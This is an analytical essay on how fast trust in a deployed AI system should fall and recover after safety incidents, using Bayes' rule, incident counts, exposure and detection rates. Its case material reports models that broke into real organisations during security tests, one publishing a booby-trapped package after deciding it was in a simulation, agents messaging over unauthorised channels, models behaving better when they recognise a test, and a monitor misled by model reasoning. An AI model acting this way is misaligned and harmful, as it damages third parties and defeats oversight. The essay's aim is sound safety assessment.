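# How fast trust in a deployed AI system should change after safety incidents

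## What it means to revise trust in an AI system

When a deployed AI system causes harm, the people responsible for it have to decide how much less to rely on it, and later how soon to rely on it fully again. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, works for months without trouble and then deletes a customer's files. The agent may have a dangerous flaw that its testers missed, or it may be a good system that has had the kind of rare failure any system has. The deletion fits both explanations, and the company running the agent has to act before it knows which is right.

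Statisticians would treat revising trust in an AI system as an estimation problem. The system has a true failure rate that nobody can observe directly, and each week of use provides a little evidence about it. The hard part is deciding how far each new piece of evidence should move the estimate. Engineers face the same problem when assessing machine parts, as do chess federations when rating players and online markets when rating sellers, so much of the mathematics already exists.

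### Trust as an estimate

"Trust" can mean two things, and after an incident one can change without the other. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, distinguishes "reliability trust", the probability that someone or something will perform as expected, from "decision trust", the willingness to depend on it in a given situation. Jøsang gives the example of a person who thinks an old rope might snap. The person refuses to climb down it in a fire drill, but does so in a real fire when there is no other way out. Their estimate of the rope hasn't changed, but refusing is now far more dangerous.

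Trust in an AI system can be treated as someone's estimate of how likely the system is to run without an incident over a stated amount of use. People use that estimate to decide on permissions, such as which files the agent may open or whether a person has to approve its commands. A hospital and a games studio can agree that an agent has a 99% chance of running for a month without an incident, and the hospital can still refuse to use it while the studio lets it work without restrictions. Both may be right, since a failure would have very different consequences for them. Trust is also separate from liking a system. Users may find an assistant quick and pleasant to work with, but that is very weak evidence about how often it will delete their files.

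The economist Oliver Williamson, whose view Jøsang reports, argued that "trust" adds nothing to reliability, utility and risk in models of economic dealings, and that the word belongs to personal relationships, where people forgive failures instead of punishing them. Defining trust as an estimate accepts most of this argument. Trust in this sense is an estimate of reliability, and the word is useful mainly as a reminder that a particular person made the estimate from particular evidence.

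The figure also applies to a particular use. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero describe an image classifier that has passed its tests for recognising wolves and then labels a Siberian husky as a wolf. A layperson accepts the label, but a dog trainer rejects it. The trainer still considers the classifier reliable overall, because one such error is within what the trainer expected from the tests. The trainer no longer trusts the classifier on huskies but still trusts it on wolves. Similarly, when an agent mishandles a database, the incident is strong evidence about its work on databases and weaker evidence about its work on spreadsheets.

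The amount of use matters just as much. Suppose each task an agent performs carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident. The agent then has a 99% chance of completing ten tasks without an incident, but only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000. Calling the agent "99% safe" therefore means little without specifying the number of tasks.

### Incidents, near misses and exposure

Official definitions of an AI incident are mostly based on harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that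 "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a list of outcomes, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

For revising trust, an incident is an event in which the system caused harm or took a seriously unsafe action, even if no harm followed. Harm alone is a natural test for laws about reporting or compensation, but it is less useful for predicting the next failure because it depends heavily on luck. If an agent wipes a live database, the company may lose its only records, or staff may restore the data from a backup within the hour. The agent did the same thing in both cases and is about as likely to do it again.

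A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. If the agent proposes the command that would wipe the database and a reviewer refuses to run it, the event is a near miss. If the command runs and the backup saves the data, the event counts as an incident because the agent has taken the unsafe action. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm act legal, a provider's report on a serious incident can include aggregate data on near misses if they form a pattern connected with that incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the main choices in designing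 such a system.

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts incidents, measured in tasks, hours or weeks. An agent with three incidents in 1,000 tasks has a far higher incident rate than one with three in ten million. Counting by the week can mislead, because if customers double their use of an agent, incidents per week will roughly double even though the agent is as safe as before. Incidents per task will stay about the same. A clean record is a stretch of exposure with no recorded incident, so an agent that nobody monitors will have one even if it causes incidents.

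### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem that fixes how far evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% probability that a system is unsafe is odds of 1 to 9. The rule then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe.

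Suppose agents come in only two kinds. Safe ones have an incident in 2% of weeks and unsafe ones in 20%. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is unsafe, and the agent has an incident in the first week. The likelihood ratio is 20/2 = 10, so the odds that the agent is unsafe rise from 1:9 to 10:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 53%.

Of 1,000 such agents, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. In one week, 18 of the safe agents and 20 of the unsafe ones have an incident. So 20 of the 38 agents that have an incident are unsafe.

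How much trust falls after an incident depends on how far ahead the company looks. The agent's chance of getting through a week without an incident drops from about 96% to about 89%, which seems small. Over ten weeks, if the agent is unchanged, the chance drops from about 75% to 44%. Two companies can therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same calculation if one is deciding whether to let the agent finish Friday's work and the other is deciding whether to sign a long contract.

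A quiet week is also evidence, but much weaker. It is 98% likely with a safe agent and 80% likely with an unsafe one, so it lowers the probability of an unsafe agent only from 10% to about 8%. It takes 12 quiet weeks to cancel the one bad week.

Revising trust in this way requires a prior, and assessors can reasonably start from different ones. An auditor who had put the chance of an unsafe agent at 1% would arrive at about 9% after the same incident. Petrolo and colleagues use this role of the prior to distinguish two kinds of trust in AI. One rests on test results alone and depends on whether the observed frequency of correct outputs is close enough to the expected one. The other is Bayesian and also takes into account what the assessor believed beforehand. The Bayesian kind is better suited to decisions after incidents, since a single incident is far too little data to estimate a frequency.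 Its drawback is that two honest assessors may disagree, and they cannot tell from the incident alone whose prior was right.

### The two errors

An assessor who revises trust too slowly can leave an unsafe system running and let more people come to harm, while one who revises too fast can withdraw a safe system because of incidents that happened by chance. The second error is easier to overlook because its victims are harder to see, but people who lose a good system have to do the work some other way, perhaps with an older model that fails more often. The person in Jøsang's burning house would make this error by refusing the rope.

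When evidence is weak, a rule that catches more unsafe agents also removes more safe ones. If the company follows the 1,000 agents from the earlier example for two weeks and withdraws each one at its first incident, it removes about 36 of the 100 unsafe agents and about 36 safe ones. If it waits until an agent has had an incident in both weeks, it will probably remove no safe agents, but it will catch only four of the unsafe ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the company needs better evidence. For example, it may learn much more from investigating why an incident happened than from knowing only that it did.

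### Who revises, and what they can do

The developer is usually the first to respond. It controls the system and has the logs, so it can roll back to an earlier version, restrict what the system may do, or pause it, sometimes within hours. But it also has a reason to revise its trust slowly, because a pause costs it revenue straight away, while much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on other people.

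Auditors exert power through the opinions they publish and can later change, since they cannot switch anything off. Financial auditing has the most developed rules for this, set in the United States by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under *AS 3105*, an auditor can qualify an opinion, give an adverse one (the accounts do not present the company's position fairly) or decline to give any. *AS 2905* covers unfavorable information that emerges after the report is published. The auditor first checks whether the information is reliable and whether the facts already existed on the date of the report. If the facts existed then and would have affected the report, and people still rely on it, the auditor advises the client to tell those people. If the client refuses, the auditor notifies the client's board, then tells regulators and known users of the report to stop relying on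 it.

When an audited AI system has an incident, it matters whether the flaw was there when the auditor signed. If it was, the audit opinion was wrong from the start. The developer may instead have changed the system since, in which case the opinion was right but has expired. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors tie every finding to stated conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A serious incident would trigger a new review. They also warn auditors against over-reacting when companies flag upcoming changes.

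Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year, from 2028 at the earliest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and describes each deviation. These reports are useful evidence about a developer, but a developer can comply fully and still run a system that has incidents.

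Regulators can investigate AI providers and compel them to act. The European Commission, for example, has had enforcement powers over providers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers only when discussions are not enough. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman was openly mentioning recalls.

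### Why rating systems are a useful model

None of these bodies publishes a formula for how far one incident should lower its trust. Chess federations face a similar problem and do have formulas for it, in rating systems such as Elo and Glicko. Federations can't observe a player's strength directly, and each game is a noisy sign of it, since strong players sometimes lose to weak ones. After each game or tournament, the federation compares the result with the one the ratings predicted and moves the player's rating by part of the difference. A champion who loses to a club player drops some points, but the champion's rating will fall to the club player's level only after a run of such losses. Online markets do something similar when they turn buyers' reviews into a seller's reputation score.

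The comparison with chess ratings has limits. Chess players win and lose often, so the federation learns something from every game, whereas a reasonably safe AI system may complete thousands of tasks between incidents. A lost game also hurts nobody, and an AI system, unlike a chess player, can be replaced overnight by a new version with the same name. Still, designers of rating systems must specify exactly how much one result should count, a decision that AI developers and regulators tend to leave to judgement.

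How fast trust should fall after an incident, and how soon anyone should act on the fall, depends on four quantities. The first is the prior, which is the estimate of the system's safety before the incident. The more evidence supports it, the less a single incident should change it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is large for an event that safe systems almost never produce and close to one for an event that all systems produce occasionally. The third is how quickly the system or its use is likely to change. The faster the expected change, the less the old record should count. The fourth is the harm that would come from suspending a safe system or continuing to use an unsafe one, which determines how far trust may fall before someone should suspend the system.

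## What one incident shows about a system

An incident report usually describes what the system did in one event and what damage followed. To weigh that event with Bayes' rule, an assessor also needs to know how often safe and unsafe systems produce such events, which the report alone can't establish. The assessor has to find out how much the system was used, whether other reports describe the same failure, how hard anyone looked for incidents, and how closely the setting resembles the one in which people rely on the system.

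### Counting the exposure

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic searched through old security tests of its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs, each one attempt at an exercise, in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Each time, Anthropic had told the model in the prompt that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a faulty test environment had left the connection open.

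Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, but the estimate is loose because there are so few events. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given expected count. Three or fewer incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time if the expected count were 8.77, and three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.62. Dividing both expected counts by 141,006 gives a 95% interval for the incident rate of roughly 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 228,000, a fourteen-fold range.

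The estimate also depends on what counts as one event. The three incidents took place across six runs, four of which attacked the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to about 1 in 23,500. In another run, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one, but counting each scan as an event would add little useful information.

The choice of denominator matters even more. In September Anthropic reported a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to security. It found the same three incidents and a fourth that staff had already discovered in August, but no others as severe. The wider search lowers the rate to about 1 in 120 million, although no model had become safer. At the other extreme, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran security exercises with internet access deliberately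 switched on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Nine in 43 is about one in five, or some 10,000 times the July rate. The ratio means little, because the July figure pools several models and AISI counted a broader class of actions. Both figures can be correct. The July rate describes how often a large and mixed set of test runs ended in a break-in, and a developer can always lower it by adding tests in which nothing could go wrong. AISI's rate describes what one model did when it had a hard security task and a live connection, which is much closer to what an assessor needs to know before giving that model such a task.

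### Whether the events are independent

The Poisson interval assumes that one incident does not make another more likely. Copies of a model break this assumption because they share weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. In the four runs that hit the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The three later runs show that the first was not a one-off, but they provide little further evidence about how Opus 4.7 would behave in a different exercise.

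Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent events a group of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of events and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent reports, and ten with a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much as 1.1.

A Bayesian calculation can be badly wrong if it treats related incidents as independent. In the earlier example, each incident carried a likelihood ratio of 10, so ten independent incidents would multiply the odds that the agent is unsafe by ten billion. If all ten came from a single flaw, they would multiply the odds by only about 10. UK AISI's results need this kind of correction too. It identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, but says they "were not separate incidents", since most came from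 one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent.

The common cause can also lie outside the model. Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that also tests models for other developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed break-ins by their models, and that Irregular then confirmed they were all part of the same issue. OpenAI likewise attributes the events in its Irregular tests to a misconfigured environment. Anyone counting announcements would have counted this shared issue as four separate cases of a developer losing control of its model.

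Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the main incident to one scenario, in which the name of a made-up company happened to match a real web domain. Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most advanced models could break into it. This is persuasive about capabilities, but less so about behaviour. The chance of an incident is the product of two factors:

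P(incident) = P(opportunity) × P(unsafe action, given the opportunity)

The faulty environment raised the first factor for every model. The second factor depends on the model, and Anthropic's three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published it. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

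Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but it had changed its mind by September. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model also looked worse after re-running. It had stopped its attack in the original run but continued in most of the others, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

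A developer can re-run an incident as many times as its resources allow, and so observe a model repeatedly in the situation that matters. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If an assessor wants to know whether another model's rate is 80% or 30%, one harmful run favors 80% by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, but eight harmful runs out of ten favor it by about 209. The extra evidence applies only to that scenario, since even a thousand runs of one exercise provide little evidence about a different one.

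### How hard anyone looked

Anthropic began its July search only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The number of recorded incidents was therefore zero on 22 July and three on 24 July. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed.

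Recorded incidents depend on detection as well as on the system:

expected recorded incidents = incident rate × detection probability × exposure

The detection probability is the chance that someone notices an incident and records it. Suppose an agent causes ten incidents a month and its owner catches 20% of them, and so reports two. If the owner then installs a monitor that catches 60%, reports will rise to six a month even though the agent behaves as before. An assessor who looks only at the number of reports would penalise the owner for installing the monitor.

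The count alone cannot separate the first two terms, so someone has to estimate detection directly. They can plant incidents in the logs and see how many the reviewers find, or compare two independent searches. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents, and the first search had caught three of them, which suggests the first search detected 75%. But with only four incidents, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. The true figure may also be lower than 75%, because both searches relied on AI reviewers and could have missed the same incidents.

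Imperfect detection can weaken the evidence from quiet weeks without weakening the evidence from recorded incidents. If a monitor catches half of all incidents in the earlier example, the weekly chance of a recorded incident falls from 2% to 1% for safe agents and from 20% to 10% for unsafe ones, so the likelihood ratio for a recorded incident is still 10. Quiet weeks count for less because some contain incidents the monitor missed, so it takes 25 of them, instead of 12, to cancel one recorded incident.

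A recorded incident is weaker evidence that a system is unsafe if unsafe systems are harder to monitor. If monitoring detects 80% of incidents involving safe agents but only 40% of those involving unsafe ones, the likelihood ratio of a recorded incident drops from 10 to 5. Anthropic found an example of this difficulty when it tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but missed the one that worried the company most, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

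Reporting rules affect incident counts in the same way as monitors. A law that sets a deadline for reporting serious incidents will produce more reports even if systems stay the same. Companies also disclose at different speeds. Irregular told the developers in late July about break-ins that had happened in May. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the firm declined to say whether clients beyond those already named had been affected. Google confirmed its case only in September. Anyone who compared the four developers' public records in August would have ranked Google best solely because of that delay.

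### What public databases can support

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly press coverage, about harm involving AI. It shows what kinds of failure occur and how they unfold, but calculating a particular system's incident rate from its entries also requires knowing how much people use the system and what share of its failures reach the press. A popular assistant can have more entries than an obscure one that fails far more often.

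The database's reports also need sorting before anyone can count them by type. The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at MIT, uses language models to do this. To provide a human baseline for the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications, but the baseline for severity was low, and the researchers had refined the model's instructions on the same ten incidents. Small changes in the tracker's severity figures therefore deserve little weight.

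People who maintain incident databases must also decide what counts as one incident. The OECD's public monitor has a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, for break-ins at three organisations between April and July. Another database could reasonably list three incidents, or treat the break-ins as part of one incident involving Irregular's faulty environment. A formula that lowers trust by a fixed amount per entry would give different results depending on this choice.

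Public reports are more useful as a source of tests. Anthropic, for example, built evaluations that recreate parts of incidents disclosed by other companies and ran its own models through them. A developer that does this can measure exposure and detection probability for itself.

### Severity and near misses

Counting incidents gives a deleted test file the same weight as a stolen customer database. Weighting by severity fixes this, but it makes the estimate depend on very few events. Suppose an agent has nine minor incidents with a weight of 1 each and one severe incident with a weight of 100. Together, they are only as informative as about 1.2 equally weighted incidents (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights). The estimate then depends mostly on the severe incident, whose weight someone chose by judgement.

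How much weight an incident gets also depends on whether severity means the damage or the model's conduct. Anthropic called the Opus 4.7 attack the most serious in its impact, since the model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, whose package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. Conduct should carry more weight than damage when forecasting the next incident.

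Keeping separate counts for minor and severe incidents avoids much of this trouble, because each class then has its own rate and likelihood ratio. A severe incident that safe systems almost never produce will lower trust sharply, without anyone having to decide how many minor ones it equals.

Near misses are more common than incidents, so their rate can be estimated more precisely. With three events the 95% interval spans a factor of 14, but with 50 it spans less than a factor of two. The rate of incidents, however, also depends on how many dangerous actions are caught. If a human reviewer blocks 95% of an agent's dangerous commands, there will be 19 near misses for every incident. If the reviewer is tired and blocks only 80%, there will be fewer near misses and four times as many incidents. Each near miss is evidence against the agent and in favour of the reviewer, so a score that adds near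 misses to incidents confuses the agent's performance with the reviewer's. If a poor score brings penalties, staff will also have a reason to stop recording near misses.

Frequent minor events predict rare severe ones only when both have the same causes in stable proportions. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a case where the proportions shifted. OpenAI measured how often agents communicated through unauthorised channels during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the total would have missed that rise.

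Minor events may still show what kind of failure to look for. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had reported milder recklessness in its models, including a model that searched for user credentials through low-level access to a computer's processes. The later incidents were of the same kind, but Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that the behaviour could become so severe.

### From testing to deployment

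Developers often test models without the protections customers get, to learn what the model itself can do. An incident in such a test may therefore make a system look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation, built after the incident, that measures how prone a model is to compromise computer infrastructure during security exercises. This tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the system prompt (its standing instructions) and surrounding software OpenAI uses in production.

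A 100-fold difference could overturn most conclusions drawn from test results, but the finding is narrow. OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary and says the comparison was with lighter, generic prompts used for research models. The phrase "can drop" also allows for smaller reductions in other conditions. A customer who runs the model with different software and instructions may benefit less. If a model oversteps in 20% of test runs, a 100-fold reduction would still leave two incidents in every 1,000 similar runs.

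A lower rate of overstepping in production affects the forecast more than it affects the evidence about the model. Suppose unsafe models overstep in 20% of test runs and safe ones in 0.2%, so a test incident has a likelihood ratio of 100. If both rates are 100 times lower in production, the test incident is still equally strong evidence that the model is unsafe, but even an unsafe model will overstep in only 0.2% of production runs. The developer may therefore reasonably keep selling the product while withdrawing the bare model from its own laboratories.

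Separate safeguards can lower the rate further, but it is hard to know by how much. Anthropic found that the security filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. That is encouraging, but a filter that misses 63% of such incidents would still block all three about 5% of the time.

Test results may also understate the danger if models behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the rate on the real internet could be higher or lower than the 30% found in the simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises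 because of better training or because they recognised the test. If they recognised the test, the improvement could disappear in deployment.

### Estimating by situation

Instead of carrying one overall rate from testing to deployment, an assessor can estimate a rate for each kind of situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for doing this with machine-learning components such as the vision system of a self-driving car. Engineers divide the operating conditions by features such as weather and time of day, then keep a separate record of successes and failures for each combination. Starting from a neutral prior, the estimate for each is

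estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

They tried it on a system that detects people in road images. The estimated success rate was 0.653 over all conditions, from 24,650 observations, and almost the same in clear daytime. In fog at dawn or dusk, the system detected five people out of 22, for an estimate of 0.25. This didn't show in the overall figure because fog made up so little of the data.

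When it is unclear which situation a failure belongs to, Herd and colleagues split the failure between the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining, the failure adds 0.8 to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. Wrong labels can distort the results. For example, mistakenly recording clear-day successes as foggy quickly makes the system look better in fog, because there are so few foggy observations to outweigh them.

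The same approach suits AI agents, whose failures also cluster. In the security evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as any other task, so it makes obvious sense to divide an agent's record by whether the tasks can be solved.

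To get an overall forecast, the assessor multiplies the incident rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs, and adds the results. Suppose an agent has an incident in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary tasks and in 1 of every 100 impossible ones. If 1% of tasks are impossible, its overall rate is about 1 in 9,100. If 10% of a new customer's tasks are impossible, the rate rises to about 1 in 990, even though the agent hasn't changed.

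The method requires enough data for every situation, and the number of situations grows quickly as features are added. Three yes-or-no features make eight situations and ten make 1,024, most of which will have few observations or none. Engineers must also think of the right features in advance. Before its 2026 incidents, for example, Anthropic had never run a test in which a security exercise gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

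## Where trust starts and what a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent has completed 100,000 tasks without a recorded incident. Its observed incident rate is zero, but no sensible company would assume it will never have one. Any estimate above zero has to draw on a prior. Assessors who start with different priors will reach much the same estimate for a system that has had hundreds of incidents, but if it has had one or none, their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more, even when all of them apply Bayes' rule correctly.

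### The rule of three

An assessor can work out what a clean record rules out without choosing a prior. If each task carries an independent probability p of an incident, the probability of getting through n tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

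p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the agent's incident rate after 100,000 clean tasks is about 3 in 100,000, or 1 in 33,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the record is too short to show it.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the same reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any death along the way would raise the total. To estimate a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are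 much more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test for those.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defending the RAND conclusion, provided that accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Most developers would say they have other evidence, such as simulations or a backup system that stops the car, but the rule of three does not account for it.

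The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.6%. If users sent it a million similar prompts a day, it could still give nearly 6,000 harmful answers.

A clean test result is stronger evidence of safety when the harm would be common in an unsafe model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the likelihood ratio between a model with a given harm rate and one with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the safer model by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and for rates around 1 in 100,000 it leaves them almost unchanged. A clean test that is good evidence about a common harm, such as rude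 answers, can therefore be very poor evidence about a rare one, such as help with a biological weapon.

Testers can learn more from a clean result by designing a test that safe and unsafe models would answer differently. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack by that team multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. With a fixed list of prompts and a 0.1% harm rate, testers would need about 4,400 clean answers to get the same increase.

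### Why testing alone runs out

Aviation rules have long asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from some aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show by testing that software meets such a target. They began with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate and so uses a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. After a clean test of length T, the observer's probability of a further period t without a failure is

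T / (T + t)

An observer who has watched software run without failure should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run just as long again without failing. For even odds of another billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have watched a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

By this formula, an agent with 10,000 clean tasks has a 99% chance of completing the next 100 without an incident, a 91% chance of completing the next 1,000, and a 50% chance of completing the next 10,000. A company can reasonably rely on a clean record to grant permissions for a short period, but that record is poor support for a permanent decision.

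A stronger prior would help, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong it has to be. Suppose engineers test a program for 1,000 hours without failure and want to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the engineers must have already given it a 46% to 50% chance before the test, so the test barely changes their estimate.

A strong prior could come from the developer's track record. A developer would need 18 successful systems out of 18 to justify a prior of 95% under the formula that Herd and colleagues use for driving conditions. Littlewood and Strigini, who apply the same formula to development methods, think the result is probably still too optimistic, because the next product may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. This objection is at least as strong for AI models, whose developers often change training methods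 and uses at the same time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, though some readers took the 1993 paper to have set a fixed limit. Littlewood and Strigini add that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, so the quality of the test is now a more important source of doubt. Irregular's faulty test environment illustrates this, because extra runs in it would not have revealed that it was connected to the internet.

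### A prior worth so many incidents

For many purposes the most convenient prior for an incident rate is a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Two numbers, a and b, describe the curve, and its mean is a/b. If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate, Bayes' rule reduces to addition. After n incidents in exposure T,

mean incident rate = (a + n) / (b + T)

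The assessor treats the prior as an earlier record of *a* incidents in *b* tasks. The pseudo-count *a* need not be a whole number.

Now suppose that the first incident comes after a clean record of length T. Just before it, the estimate is a/(b + T), and just after it, (a + 1)/(b + T). Dividing one by the other gives

(a + 1) / a

The first incident therefore triples the estimated rate if a = 0.5, doubles it if a = 1, and raises it by only 10% if a = 10. These multipliers don't depend on the length of the clean record, which cancels out. A longer record lowers the estimate, so the rise is smaller in absolute terms.

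The table follows three assessors who all begin with an estimate of one incident per million tasks. The agent completes four million tasks without an incident and then has one.

| Pseudo-count (a) | Pseudo-exposure (b) | Estimate before the incident, per million tasks | Estimate after it | Clean tasks needed to undo the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 million | 0.11 | 0.33 | 9 million |
| 1 | 1 million | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5 million |
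| 10 | 10 million | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.4 million |

The assessor with a = 10 hardly changes their estimate after either the four million clean tasks or the incident. The assessor with a = 0.5 became the most optimistic of the three during the clean tasks, and revises their estimate the most after the incident. Under this prior, the number of clean tasks needed to undo the first incident equals the average gap between incidents that the assessor expected just before it. Someone who expected one incident every five million tasks needs five million more clean ones to return to that estimate.

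With a gamma prior, the chance of t further tasks without an incident is

((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + n)

When a = 1, the first incident squares the chance of completing a given period without another incident. That chance falls from 99% to 98% for a short period and from 50% to 25% for a long one.

By choosing a, the assessor claims a level of certainty about the rate. With a = 10, the assessor is 95% sure that the true rate lies between about half the estimate and 1.7 times the estimate. With a = 1, the range runs from a fortieth of the estimate to 3.7 times it. Few people know a new AI model well enough to justify a = 10. They could justify it if the model belonged to a large family of similar systems whose incident rates were all close together, or if the model itself had already had about ten incidents over a known amount of use. A clean record wouldn't justify it, because use without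 incidents increases b but doesn't change a.

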